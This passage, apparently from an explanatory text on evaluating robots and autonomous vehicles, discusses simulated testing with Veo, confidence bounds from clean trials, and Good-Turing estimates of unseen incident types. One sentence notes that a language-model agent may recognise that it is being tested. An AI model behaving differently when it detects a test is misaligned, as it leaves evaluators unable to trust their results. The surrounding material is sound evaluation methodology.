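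Real tests of rare hazards are slow and sometimes dangerous, so most testing will happen in simulation. A simulated test is valid for a given purpose if its results agree with real ones. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, December 2025) checked this agreement with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot.

The team trained Veo, a video model, to predict what the robot's four cameras would see after a given sequence of movements. The team ran eight versions of a robot policy inside Veo on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. People watched the eight-second videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The team compared the results with real trials of the same combinations.

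It used two measures of agreement between simulation and reality. Pearson correlation is 1 if simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. Mean maximum rank violation is based on pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, the violation is the largest real difference in success between it and any policy it is misranked against. The measure is the average of these violations over all policies, so zero means a perfect ranking.

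Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials, and the simulator gives 50%, 30% and 35%. The simulator reverses the order of the last two, whose real rates differ by 0.05. The ranking error is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03, and the correlation between real and simulated rates is 0.91. The simulator looks good by both measures, although every success rate it gives is at least 20 points too low.

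Veo showed a milder version of this pattern. In ordinary scenes, it ranked the eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. That may be good enough for choosing between two policies, as in the equal-cost comparison, but not for claiming that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

To test unfamiliar scenes, the team altered a photograph of the table with an image editor, used Veo to fill in the other camera views, and recreated the edited scene with real objects. They added a coloured cloth as the background, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, Veo correctly predicted that the soft toys would affect performance least, the background more, and the new object most. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with real success rates and a ranking error of 0.06, though a correlation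 across so few kinds of change is fragile.

Veo's simulations were less useful for distinguishing between policies when the robots had to handle new objects. All the policies did badly at this, and noise easily hides small differences between low success rates. So the simulator distinguished between policies least well under the change that was hardest for the robots, where the distinction matters most for a test of robustness.

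A newer system, described in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, agrees even more closely with real results overall. Over 4,188 simulated runs of eight policies, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials. But this correlation is based on average performance, so a simulator could achieve it and still simulate every flood incorrectly.

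### Why a simulated failure counts for more than a success

The Gemini Robotics Team also used Veo to look for unsafe behaviour. A Gemini model selected scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, so nobody could tell from the instruction alone whether the robot would act safely. In one, a person's hand was near a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated robot touched the hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors were still on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

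According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3*, the lead researchers on Genie 3 acknowledge that its simulations aren't reliable enough to guarantee that an agent will perform correctly in the real world. But an agent's failure in the simulations can show that it is unreliable, so looking for failures is a good use of an imperfect simulator.

This is partly because a claim that an agent copes with floods covers a great many floods, so one confirmed failure refutes it, while 1,000 successes still leave other floods untested.

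The simulator's errors add to the asymmetry. The world model that Guo and colleagues trained on expert demonstrations showed 55% of real failures as successes, but only 6.7% of real successes as failures. Suppose a policy really fails in 10% of trials, and the simulator makes errors at those rates. If a simulated trial fails, the chance that the real one would fail rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.45) / (0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.067),

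which is about 43%. If the simulated trial succeeds, the chance of a real failure drops only to about 6%.

More than half of the simulated failures in this example are still false alarms. Veo sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere while the gripper is busy with another, and that alone could make a robot fail. But a developer can rerun a few dozen simulated failures on real hardware to see which ones recur. Doing the same for thousands of successes would defeat the purpose of simulating. With language-model agents, success is even weaker evidence of robustness, because the model may have recognised the test.

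### What 3,000 clean trials establish

The calculation behind the figure of 300 million miles without a fatal crash works for any independent trials. After n trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that limit is 0.1%. One failure raises it to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n, or 0.21%.

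The limit applies only to the distribution the trials came from. The agent in the earlier coverage example could pass all 3,000 generated trials and still fail in at least 0.2% of real situations, twice the limit.

It is also easy to overstate how independent the trials are. A developer might make 3,000 trials from 100 scenes by running each scene with 30 combinations of weather and car colour. If an agent that handles one version of a scene nearly always handles the other 29, the test provides little more information than 100 independent trials would, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

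A large fleet can now drive the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock called for in 2016, so mileage has become a practical way to measure common kinds of crash. It is still impractical for individual rare hazards. If a hazard occurs once in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 billion miles to encounter it 3,000 times.

### The chance that the next incident is of a new type

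No test can include a situation that nobody has thought of, but a log of past incidents can indicate how often such situations will arise. The method is named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. If n incidents have been sorted into types, and f₁ types have occurred exactly once, then

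chance that the next incident is of an unseen type ≈ f₁/n.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 incidents, and 120 of them are the only one of their type. Any of the 10,000 could have arrived last, and it would have been new to the fleet only if no other incident shared its type. That is true of 120 of them, so the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 1.2%. The exact result applies to a log with one more incident, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, but the difference is negligible at this size. At 50 incidents a month, the fleet would meet a new type about every seven weeks.

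The estimate gives only the total for all unseen types, not what they are or how dangerous they might be. It also relies on future incidents coming from the same source as past ones. A fleet that expands from Phoenix to a city with snow and trams will probably face more surprises than estimated from its log.

### Matching real incidents to generated ones

The developer can use the same log to estimate coverage. They mark each incident type that the generator produces often enough to be useful, then count the incidents of those types. If these make up 9,700 of the 10,000 incidents, estimated coverage is 97%.

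This works only if the developer settled the generator's list before looking at the incidents. If the developer instead adds every logged type to the generator, all 10,000 incidents match and estimated coverage is 100%. But about 1.2% of future incidents will be of types that aren't in the log, so true coverage is about 98.8% unless the generator happens to produce some of those types too. To measure coverage fairly, the developer needs incidents logged after the list was settled.

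The log should also include hazards that the agent handled well. If training on generated floods works, floods stop causing incidents, so a log of incidents alone would omit them and make the generator's coverage look worse than it is.

Both estimates depend heavily on where the developer draws the line between types. The table uses invented figures for the same 10,000 incidents.

| Incidents sorted by | Types seen once | Chance that the next is new | Incidents matching a generated type |
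|---|---|---|---|
| Broad category, such as "obstacle" | 1 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Hazard, such as "flood" | 120 | 1.2% | 97% |
| Hazard, speed limit and time of day | 900 | 9% | 78% |
| Every recorded detail | 10,000 | 100% | 0% |

Sorted by hazard, Waymo's generated cul-de-sac covers the San Antonio flood. Sorted by hazard and speed limit, it doesn't.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found the same effect in real data. They first sorted 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people into 14 activities. Accounting for the sensor's tilt gave 44 types, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each refinement, more of the same recordings fell into types with too few examples to learn from. In another collection, sorted more finely still, about 95% of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

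A sensible rule is to put two incidents in the same type if a policy that copes with one nearly always copes with the other. The developer can check this by testing policies on both, and the resulting types may differ from the ones a person would choose. Human Go players would put the ring patterns that defeated KataGo in one type, but under this rule they formed several types for KataGo.
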